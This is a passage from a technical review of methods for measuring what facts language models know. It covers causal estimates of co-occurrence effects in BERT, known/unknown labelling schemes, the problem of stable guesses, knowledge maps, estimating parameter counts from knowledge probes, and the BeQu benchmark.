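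They then drew a causal graph, a diagram of which factors they believed influence which others. It determines which confounds Z to adjust for when estimating the effect of a cause X on an outcome Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over all values z of the confounds. The expression do(X) means setting X to a chosen value, as an experimenter would, instead of observing it. For the subject-with-object hypothesis, X is whether an object is the subject's most frequent companion, Y is whether the model predicts that object, and Z is how often the two occur together, in five broad ranges. The researchers matched each most frequent object with the next most frequent one for the same subject and prompt. The estimated effect is the difference in the probability of Y when X is true and when it is false.

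The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The third row gives the average effect across 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern with object | Subject with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 versions of BERT-base | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
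| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

By these estimates, BERT-base becomes about 19 points more likely to predict an object if that object is the one that appears most often with the subject. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text has a much smaller effect. For the retrained RoBERTa, the wording of the template had the larger effect. The researchers suggest this is because RoBERTa, unlike BERT and ALBERT, was not also trained on a task about how sentences follow one another.

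A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would have estimated effects of 1.62, 0 and 0.23, so correct answers alone can't explain the results. Models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, mostly had effects near zero. But their estimates for pattern with object ranged from −3.5 to 3.6, so the estimate of 3.1 for the smallest ALBERT model could be noise.

The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the 25 versions of BERT-base, the effect of subject with object was 57.7 points for "manufacturer" and 57.6 for "capital of", but only 1.9 for "place of birth" and almost zero for "occupation". A small effect doesn't mean the model knows the facts, because the model may be guessing in some other way. The effect of pattern with object was largest for "member of" and "genre", at about 50 points.

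All the estimates depend on the assumption that the causal graph includes every factor that influences both cause and outcome. The data can't confirm this, and Elazar and colleagues left it to later work to test how much a missing factor would change the results.

The method probably misses the effect of names that reveal the answer, especially for "manufacturer". Every sentence that mentions the Fiat Multipla by its full name also contains "Fiat", so the two often occur together. BERT can also copy "Fiat" from the prompt. The name would then cause both the high count and the answer, and the method would wrongly attribute the answer to the count. Most of LAMA's "manufacturer" questions have this problem, so much of the 57.7-point effect could come from copying. Repeating the estimate without those questions would show how much.

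No one appears to have published the same analysis for the strongest models of 2026. It requires access to a model's training text, so researchers outside the companies that train these models could do it only for open models such as OLMo.

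## Labelling single facts as known or unknown

The link between popularity and accuracy is a trend across many facts, but some uses of a benchmark need each fact labelled as known or unknown. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed such labels for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, their study of fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples.

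Researchers sorted Wikidata facts from EntityQuestions into those that PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew and those it didn't, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and learning them led to more errors on facts it had known. After long training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8 percent of the test questions in its best-known category, compared with 98.4 percent after equally long training on facts it knew well. In another experiment, half the training facts were unknown, and the researchers replaced the unknown facts' answers with "I don't know". The model then declined about four questions in ten and answered 61.8 percent of the rest correctly, up from 43.0 percent when it answered every question.

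The reliability of these findings depends on the accuracy of the labels. Other researchers have used the same scheme, for instance in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

### Four definitions of knowing

The simplest definition, which LAMA uses, counts a fact as known if the model's top answer to one question is correct. A stricter definition requires correct answers to several versions of the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses four questions per fact, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject. It samples eight answers to each question and counts the fact as known only if most of the model's gradable answers to all four questions are correct.

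The third definition depends on how often sampled answers are right. Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts per question, each with four solved examples of the same relation. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled from the model's probabilities. They graded the resulting 170 answers per fact by exact match.

| Label | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
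|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | every greedy answer is correct | 24% | founder of Science of Mind: Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers are correct | 23% | capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | only sampled answers are ever correct | 17% | Scott McGrew's work: journalist |
| Unknown | no answer is correct | 36% | location of Benedict: Hubbard County |

The last two examples show how artifacts can affect the labels. The model's other answers about McGrew included film director, actor and musician, so "journalist" may be a lucky guess at a common occupation. Several US states have a place called Benedict. Exact match would also reject "Minnesota", even though Hubbard County is in that state.

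To check the Unknown label, Gekhman and colleagues tested the model on these questions after fine-tuning it on other facts. It never got more than 3.2 percent of them right, so the label predicts well which questions the model will fail to answer. But the check can't detect wrong gold answers, because a model that knows the correct answer to such a question will still be marked wrong.

The fourth definition looks for information inside the model. *Inside-Out* trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal representation of a question with a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. Knowledge of a fact is then

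K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

The model fully knows the fact if K = 1. The same formula works with other scores, such as the probability of generating each answer. In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's average K was 40 percent higher in relative terms than the best K from the models' output probabilities.

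### One fact, several labels

*Inside-Out* gives detailed scores for the question about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name. The next table applies the definitions to the answers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. As before, both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" count as correct.

| The model knows the fact if | Result for the Volvo B58 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| its most probable answer is correct | "BMW" has a probability of 76% | unknown |
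| it is right under every wording | it fails under the original wording | unknown |
| at least 75% of sampled answers are correct | "Volvo" has a probability of 1.2% | unknown |
| at least one sampled answer is correct | "Volvo" appeared among 1,000 samples | weakly known |
| it rates correct answers above wrong ones when asked to check them | K = 5/8, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 98% | partly known |
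| a probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones | K = 8/8 | known |

The label in the fourth row depends on the number of samples. "Volvo" has a 1.2 percent chance of appearing in each sample, so it has about a 9 percent chance of appearing at least once in 8 samples and an 86 percent chance in 160.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so as a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate. It was also trained partly on other questions about manufacturers, whose products often carry the maker's name. It could have learned to score answers higher when they repeat a word from the question, which would put both Volvo answers first. The average results are more convincing because they also cover questions about spouses, authors and record labels, which seldom contain the answer.

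### How often a label is wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 facts and a model knows 100 of them. Also suppose that one gold answer in ten is wrong, and that the model's guesses match the gold answer for a fifth of the facts it doesn't know.

| | Matches the gold answer: labelled known | Does not match: labelled unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Facts it doesn't know | 180 | 720 | 900 |
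| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 "known" labels are correct, compared with almost 99 percent of the "unknown" labels.

In general, if k is the share of facts the model knows, e the share of wrong gold answers and g the share of unknown facts that it guesses correctly, the share of "known" labels that are right is

k(1 − e) / [k(1 − e) + (1 − k)g].

For strong models, the problem is reversed, and the "unknown" labels need checking instead. A model that knows 900 of the 1,000 facts matches 810 gold answers through knowledge and 20 by guessing, so about 98 percent of its "known" labels are right. But it knows 90 of the 170 facts labelled "unknown".

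If the error rates are known, the total is easy to correct. In the first example, the model's score is 0.27, and (0.27 − g) / (1 − e − g) = 0.07 / 0.7 gives the true share of 10 percent. But the correction can't show which 90 of the 270 facts the model knows, and a developer needs that information to choose facts for fine-tuning.

A model that always said "I don't know" when it lacked a fact would have g = 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading encourage models to guess instead. Most benchmarks give 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

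### Why asking again does not remove a guess

Repeated sampling can expose lucky guesses, but only if the model guesses differently each time. The table shows how many of the 900 unknown facts would pass two tests based on eight samples.

| How the model guesses | At least six of eight correct | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time, with a one-in-five chance of being right | 1 | 749 |
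| Makes the same guess every time, and is right for a fifth of the facts | 180 | 180 |

Requiring six correct answers before labelling a fact as known removes nearly all random guesses but none of the stable ones. Accepting a single correct answer is worse than not sampling at all if guesses are random.

Stable guesses are common because sampling only draws from the probabilities the model already has. If a French-sounding name leads a model to give "French" a probability of 95 percent, at least six of eight samples will be "French" about 99 percent of the time. The samples all come from the same association with the name, so their agreement adds no evidence that the model knows the person's language.

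Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers with this kind of stability in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

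They also tested a detector that measures disagreement between samples. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The samples for a self-consistent error never disagree, so the low AUROC for these errors follows almost directly from their definition and is less informative than the finding about model size.

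*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar failure among answers that models assigned a probability of at least 95 percent. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model.

These studies are about wrong answers, but a correct guess can be just as stable. This is a problem for any definition based on confidence alone. Wang and Lu also require accuracy in their definition of the knowledge boundary, but their formula contains only confidence:

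P(within the boundary) = σ(β(T − E)).

Here E is the entropy of the reply, T is a threshold, β sets how sharp the boundary is, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so a confident guess would count as knowledge even if it were wrong. *HACK* (2025) found that models were also highly certain in 9 to 43 percent of their wrong answers about facts they did know.

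Comparing models helps catch some stable errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. The overlap could be higher on Wikidata questions, where different models may guess the same common answer or use the same clue in a name.

### Sorting correct answers by how the model reached them

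Saynova and colleagues addressed guessing more directly. They sorted completions into four types based on whether the model completed a fact at all, whether its answer was stable across wordings, and whether the answer could have come from a cue in the name or the template.

| Type | States a fact | Stable across wordings | Explained by a cue | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | no | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
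| Guesswork | yes | no | – | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Cue-based answer | yes | yes | yes | "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" → "Hell" |
| Exact recall | yes | yes | no | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

A cue in the name or the template could explain 510 of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct fact completions. Only 478 (40 percent) passed as exact recall. Most of the remaining 221 were about subjects with a page-view figure below 1,000, which the researchers considered too obscure for the model to have memorized.

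The model may still have known some of the 510 facts, and some of the 478 are uncertain too. That dataset has only one wording per fact, so Saynova's team could not check whether the answers were stable across wordings. Their own list of recalled facts, built with several wordings, still includes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" → "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of pop music named after a district of Tokyo, so the model may have guessed the country from the name.

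The popularity threshold also makes these labels unsuitable for testing whether models know fewer facts about obscure subjects. Under this definition, no fact about an obscure subject can count as recalled, so the test would show that models know fewer of them, whatever the models had stored.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Another way to get reliable "unknown" labels is to write questions that have no answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 960 questions based on existing tests, such as trivia and medical exams, with 240 that a program generated. Of the 240, 96 are about invented names, 84 connect plausible things through a relation that no source supports, and 60 leave out information needed to determine a single answer. A model should answer the 960 and decline the 240.

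The team also tested whether the wording alone could separate the two groups. They trained a simple classifier on 120 of the questions, using only short sequences of letters and words, and applied it to the other 1,080, where its AUROC was 0.98. At the default cut-off, it flagged 46 percent of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. "Observatory", "composer" and "festival" were among the words that marked a question as unanswerable. The classifier had no information about which observatories exist, so it must have used differences in how the two groups were written.

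Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall result of nine models, declining 92 percent of the unanswerable questions and 6 percent of the answerable ones. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question but also 36 percent of the answerable ones, so part of its success came from a general tendency to decline. The classifier's success doesn't prove that Qwen3.5-9B used the same clues, because Qwen3.5-9B wasn't trained on the benchmark's labels. But a model could do well by reacting to the style of a question, and Meng and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof of self-knowledge.

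Unanswerable questions also differ from questions about real facts that a model lacks. A model may decline to give an invented composer's birthplace because the name is unfamiliar, yet guess the birthplace of a real composer whose name appears often in its training text.

### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues produced what they believe is the largest set of facts labeled as known or unknown. The 791,060 facts come from the text of Arabic Wikipedia, not from a knowledge graph. A language model wrote the Arabic and English questions and recorded the sentence that supports each answer. A different model checked 1,500 gold answers against those sentences and found no contradictions, though 12 percent of the sentences did not fully establish the answer.

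The gold answers may therefore be more reliable than Wikidata's. But the facts aren't grouped into relations, so there is no majority baseline to show how easy they are to guess.

The team tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per question and labelled a fact known if at least 75 percent were right, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. A fact with one right answer in eight is unknown under this rule, but Gekhman's team would have called it at least weakly known.

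Between 67 and 93 percent of the facts were labelled unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, at least 58 percent were unknown for every model. When one model was tested again, 98.9 percent of the unknown labels and 93.3 percent of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6 percent of the weak labels did. The repeat test measures random variation between samples, so it would not reveal guesses that a model makes consistently.

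*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* compares models by Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in either. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

Large sets overlap a great deal by chance, however. If two models have shares a and b of the facts in their sets, and the sets are independent, the expected overlap is

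ab / (a + b − ab).

If two models each leave 90 percent of facts unknown, the overlap expected by chance is 0.82 for unknown facts and only 0.05 for known ones. In Arabic, the observed overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known facts. Relative to chance, the models therefore overlap more on known facts than on unknown ones. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that absolute overlap matters more for reusing one model's labels for another.

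Such reuse works moderately well. When one model's map marked a fact as unknown, the fact was also unknown to a model from another family 76 to 99 percent of the time. That is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming the second model knows nothing. Some of this overlap may come from the test itself, since a badly worded question or a missing alias can make every model fail.

### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

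Aijaz's team argue that the models lack the unknown facts rather than merely failing to retrieve them. Their first evidence is that, for 91 to 98 percent of the unknown facts, the models gave no correct answer in eight samples. But a fact with eight valid samples can have at most one correct answer if it is labelled unknown, so this figure only separates facts with no correct answers from facts with one. Even many failures don't show that a fact is absent. For 9 percent of the questions in *Inside-Out*, none of 1,000 samples was correct, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

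Their second piece of evidence comes from probes of three of the models. Using the internal state just before an answer, a probe could separate known facts from those with no correct samples, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The internal state therefore contains information about whether the model will succeed. But it would probably contain this information whether the fact was missing or the model had stored it and could not retrieve it. A better test would check whether a probe can pick the right answer from a list, as in *Inside-Out*.

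*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to separate storage from retrieval using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers give a model the original text that precedes the answer, usually about 100 words, and ask it to continue the text or answer a question. They count a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task are right. They then ask four separate questions about the fact without that text.

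By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly 25 to 34 percent when they had to answer immediately. The gap was wider for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and could recall 63.3 percent of the encoded ones. For the most-viewed fifth, it had encoded 99.5 percent and could recall 84.6 percent of the encoded ones.

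The definitions create some of this gap. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as having encoded a fact, but all four questions to count as knowing it. If it had a 90 percent chance of passing each task or question, and the results were independent, it would appear to have encoded 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66 percent (0.9⁴), even though retrieval is no harder in one test than in the other. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The original text may also make some answers easier to guess, although the builders tried to remove guessable facts.

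Other results in the study still point to retrieval failures. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when questions were in the original direction, but 74 percent when they were reversed, as in asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Reversed questions were no harder when models only had to choose the answer from a list.

Thinking, the text a model generates before its final answer, also helped with recall. With thinking, models trained to do this recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall immediately, but at most 20 percent of those they had not encoded.

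That difference supports the claim by Aijaz's team better than their own two arguments do. When they turned on thinking in Gemma 4 12B, the share of known facts rose only from 6.5 to 9.0 percent in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7 percent in English. For gpt-oss-120B, a setting that made the model think roughly 20 times as long raised the share in Arabic from 11.5 to 16.1 percent. If most of the unknown facts were stored but hard to retrieve, thinking would probably have raised these shares more. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different facts, models and definitions of knowing.

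The two studies may both be right about the facts they tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that the strongest commercial models encode nearly all of a set of fairly prominent facts. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, failed to encode 23 percent of the same facts, and the 1-billion-parameter version failed to encode 85 percent. Smaller models could well lack most of the more obscure facts in Arabic Wikipedia.

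The Arabic maps are good evidence of which questions these models fail to answer, which is nearly all a developer needs to know to decide when to search for documents. They are weaker evidence of what the models have stored. To test storage directly, one could prompt the same five models with the Arabic articles up to the point where each answer appears.

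## From rare facts to claims about a model's whole knowledge

A researcher could label every fact in a benchmark correctly and still not know how much the model knows overall. Estimating that also requires generalizing from the facts in the sample to all the facts outside it.

The hard part of measuring a model's knowledge is choosing which list of facts to sample from, and the size of the sample is rarely the problem. If someone drew 1,400 facts at random from a fixed list, a model's score on them would usually be within about 3 percentage points of its score on the whole list, even if the list had a billion facts. But the score on the whole list can depend heavily on which facts it includes. Suppose a model knows 80 percent of the facts about famous entities and 5 percent of the rest, and that famous entities account for 1 percent of the facts in a database but 90 percent of the facts that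 readers look up. The model then knows about 6 percent of the database and 72.5 percent of what readers look up, so a claim about "how much the model knows" means little unless it specifies the list of facts.

### From accuracy to parameter counts

Li built Incompressible Knowledge Probes to estimate the size of models whose makers don't publish parameter counts. The argument has five premises:

1. Some facts cannot be worked out from other facts. A model that gives the founding year of an obscure college must have stored it or guessed it.
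2. Storage is limited. Published estimates range from about 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits, enough to pick out one of roughly 500 plausible years.
3. Models store common facts first, so a larger model reaches further into the long tail.
4. The 1,400 questions show how far a model reaches.
5. The relation between accuracy and size among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, also holds for closed models.

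The first two premises alone establish very little. At 9 bits each, 1,400 answers total 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters, and the smallest model in the study has 135 million. The size estimates depend on the other three premises, under which each rare fact in the test represents a vast number of rare facts outside it.

A model gets a score for each of the seven levels, with no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal, and its accuracy A is the average of the seven. For 93 open-weight models, the best-fitting line is

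A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91), and a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. To estimate a closed model's size, Li solves the equation for N. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, which gives 4.7 trillion parameters.

Five more points of accuracy double N. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The 90 percent interval extends about threefold either way, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

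Even that interval is probably too narrow. The 93 models exclude some that refused too often or had apparently lost knowledge in later training. A closed model could have the same problems without outsiders knowing. Hermes 3, which has 405 billion parameters and declines most hard questions, is estimated at 22 billion. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion and is estimated at 1.5 trillion.

### Does the filter create the link with size?

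Six reference models determined the levels. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. Level 7 is for questions that all six miss. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed, which removed about 15 percent of the candidates.

Under these rules, the first reference model should answer only level 1, the second only levels 1 and 2, and so on. Their scores should therefore rise in steps of 1/7, from 1/7 to 6/7, and the measured scores are close to these values.

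| Reference model | Parameters | Score by design | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not public | 86% | 86% |

For the five models of known size, a line fitted to the scores set by design rises 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.99. Li found almost the same slope for all 93 models. The straightness and slope of the published line therefore partly reflect the choice of reference models, whose sizes are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

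The filter can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose models A and B each know 300 of 1,000 facts, and 200 of those are the same. If a researcher treats A as the stronger model and drops the 100 facts that only B knows, A scores 300 out of 900 (33 percent) and B scores 200 out of 900 (22 percent). Li argues that questions only the weaker model answers correctly are usually ambiguous. Some are, but a small model can also know a fact that a larger one lacks, or make a lucky guess.

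However, the filter doesn't guarantee that other models fall on the line. Llama 3.3 70B wasn't used to choose the questions, and its score still implies a plausible 113 billion parameters. Scores on SimpleQA, an OpenAI factual test that doesn't use this filter, also track size well, with an R² of 0.90 across ten open-weight models, compared with 0.99 for Li's benchmark on the same ten. Larger models do answer more of these questions, though the filter may explain some of the unusually tight fit.

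Leaving out one reference model at a time cannot show how much the selection of questions affects the fitted line, because the omitted model has already helped to select them. A better test would restore the dropped questions and refit the line.

### Difficulty and rarity

The levels have names such as "Common Reference Knowledge" and "Long-Tail Knowledge", but their boundaries depend on which models answered correctly. The date of the Battle of Hastings is at level 3, although it is well known.

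Before Li revised the benchmark, every Wikidata question in the two hardest levels asked for a founding year. The easier levels also asked about capitals, composers and architects. Lower scores on the hard levels could therefore come partly from this difference in question types. The original questions supported a claim about the founding years of certain institutions and places, which is much narrower than a claim about rare facts.

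How often models get a founding year right isn't even closely related to how famous the entity is. The next table groups entities by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them and gives the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Language editions | Questions about names | Questions about founding years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

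The top group has only 39 questions, so its lower figure for years may be due to chance, but the type of entity also matters. Among entities covered by similar numbers of editions, models scored about 50 points higher on the founding years of journals than on those of towns and other places. Li's explanation is that bibliographies constantly repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date seldom appears outside the history section of its article, so even a famous town can have a founding date that is rarely mentioned.

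Rarity still plays a part in how hard a question is. For 78 questions with page-view data, the correlation between views and the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77. The revised questions also cover 16 kinds of Wikidata fact. But 259 of the 600 questions in the three hardest levels are about computer scientists, so the sample of rare facts is still unusual.

Scores on the hardest level are also poor evidence of stored facts. Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest models, scored 12 percent there, while GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent. Guessing probably explains part of the small model's score. A model asked about a researcher must give their field and an example of their work, and the right field alone earns half credit. Since 62 of the 345 researchers work in computer security, always giving that field would score about 9 percent on these questions.

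### Criticism and a revised estimate

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a level. The paper said these scores were left negative, but the code set them to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and made the line flatter, so the same high score corresponded to a larger estimated size.

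When Sturb and LawrenceC left negative scores as they were and removed 131 questions they had flagged as ambiguous or wrong, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. The 90 percent interval widened from threefold to almost sixfold in either direction. They treat the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and they don't endorse the lower figure.

In a reply, Li agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under other reasonable choices, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The reply also reports that, with the original scoring, all the questions together gave an estimate of about 41 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the Wikidata questions alone gave about 163 trillion. If both sets were fair samples of the same body of knowledge, they should give similar sizes.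 Gemini 3.1 Pro is an extreme case because it was used to help define the levels, but a fourfold difference is larger than the interval allows for.

The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, which removes the problem of negative scores. Li also tried penalties of up to two points per wrong answer. R² stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, so it helps little in choosing among them, but the estimates changed much more. The heaviest penalty raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses to answer, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, and lowered the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

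The broader findings held up better. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a model's size. They also confirmed that, in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts accuracy better than the number used per token, though they think the published comparison exaggerates the difference.

### BeQu: asking for everything

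Giordano and Razniewski object that a set of questions can reveal only the knowledge its builders thought to ask about. BeQu's open requests, which models answer with lists of triples, are meant to avoid this. The test has four steps:

1. They draw titles at random from Wikipedia and filter them until they have 10,000 entities.
2. For each entity, they collect the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, extracts about 110 reference triples from the article and from search snippets of the pages.
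3. To measure precision, they find the ten most relevant passages for each triple the model produced. A second language model, Gemma 4 26B, judges whether the passages support the triple, contradict it or leave it open.
4. To measure recall, the same judge decides whether the model's list of triples implies each reference triple.

The main experiment covered 20 models on 500 of the entities, with five runs per model. The table shows a selection.

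| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

No model reached 35 percent recall. F1 generally rose with size among the ten open-weight models (a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of parameter count), but there were clear exceptions. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 0.119, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.203. Models that produced more triples did not always score higher. Qwen 3.5 27B produced about 60 per entity and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 13, but Gemini had the higher F1.

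Recall depends on how readily a model states facts as well as on what it has stored. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities, and its recall was 17.2 percent. At the highest setting, it returned nothing for 15 and its recall rose to 30.6 percent, although its stored facts were the same. GPT-5.4 gave empty lists for 32 of 100 people, more than for any other type of entity, which may reflect training to protect privacy.

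Models can also answer too readily. When the researchers asked about 100 entities that don't exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The judge passed two basic checks. It accepted 91.5 percent of triples taken from the Wikipedia articles and only 2.2 percent of triples whose object came from a different entity. But swapped objects are fairly easy to reject, and a birth year off by one would be a harder test. On 200 real cases, the judge agreed with people 84 percent of the time for precision and 75 percent for recall.

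Precision also understates how often models are right. Across all models, the judge labeled 11.5 percent of the sampled triples as contradicted and 24.2 percent as neither supported nor contradicted. Some triples in the second group are true but don't appear in the ten retrieved passages. For example, one triple gave an Indian college's location as Rajarhat, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

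### The selection that remains

BeQu has no fixed questions, but it still selects which entities to include. Its minimums for article length and number of Wikidata statements exclude much of the long tail. Llama 4 Scout then rated each entity for how informative, unambiguous and suitable it was, and the researchers dropped any with a low rating. The rating prompt contains only the entity's name, so entities outside Llama 4 Scout's knowledge may have been less likely to be included.

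The reference triples are a selection too. About 85 percent come from search snippets, so they depend on what a search engine ranked highly and what Llama 4 Scout extracted. They also seem to contain many repeats, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13 triples per entity covered about a quarter of the 110 reference triples, or roughly two for each triple it produced. Recall therefore probably gives extra weight to facts that many pages repeat.

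The number of web pages also affects measured recall. In a check on 100 entities, 20 pages contained only 41 percent of the information in 200 pages. If Giordano and Razniewski had used 200 pages and GPT-5.4's lists had covered none of the added facts, its recall could have fallen from 26 percent to about 11 percent.

The wording of the request also affects which facts a model lists. Llama 4 Scout had an F1 of 0.114 with the standard prompt and 0.198 when it was first asked which relations applied to the entity and then asked about each relation separately.

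### Ranking, tracking and totals

Artifacts that affect all models about equally can leave their ranking unchanged. For example, if a tenth of the gold answers are wrong, every model loses points, but the order may stay the same. Li's benchmark and BeQu share 17 models, and their published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.92, using the thinking version of a model where Li tested it both with and without thinking. The two methods are so different that their rankings would be unlikely to agree this well if artifacts determined the order.

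Most of that agreement comes from separating strong models from weak ones. Among the top eight, the correlation is only about 0.57. GPT-5.4 is second on BeQu but sixth on Li's benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is seventh on BeQu but third on Li's. Artifacts that favour particular models do the most harm when comparing these top models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's role in setting the levels may help other Google models, and refusals and prompt wording can change the order of close competitors. On BeQu, GPT-5.4 beat DeepSeek V3.2 with four of six prompt formats and lost narrowly with the other two.

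Tracking a model family over time is riskier, because developers may change both what a model knows and how readily it answers. On Li's benchmark, Claude Opus fell from 73.5 percent in version 4.6 to 61.9 percent in version 4.8, while refusals became much more common. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, F1 on BeQu rose from 0.165 to 0.417, but accuracy on Li's questions fell from 75.8 to 68.7 percent. Both results could occur with little change in stored knowledge if the newer model lists facts more readily but declines hard questions more often. Outdated gold answers and test questions that leak into training data can also create false trends.

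Trends across many developers are more reliable. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 1.3 points a month if knowledge had followed the pattern some researchers report for reasoning, where the size needed for a given performance halves every 3.5 months. More frequent refusals could hide a real gain if they score the same as wrong answers. But the first version of the benchmark, which scored refusals above wrong answers, also showed no gain, and Sturb and LawrenceC found none with other statistical controls. These results are good evidence that open-weight models of a given size have not become much better at recalling facts of this kind.

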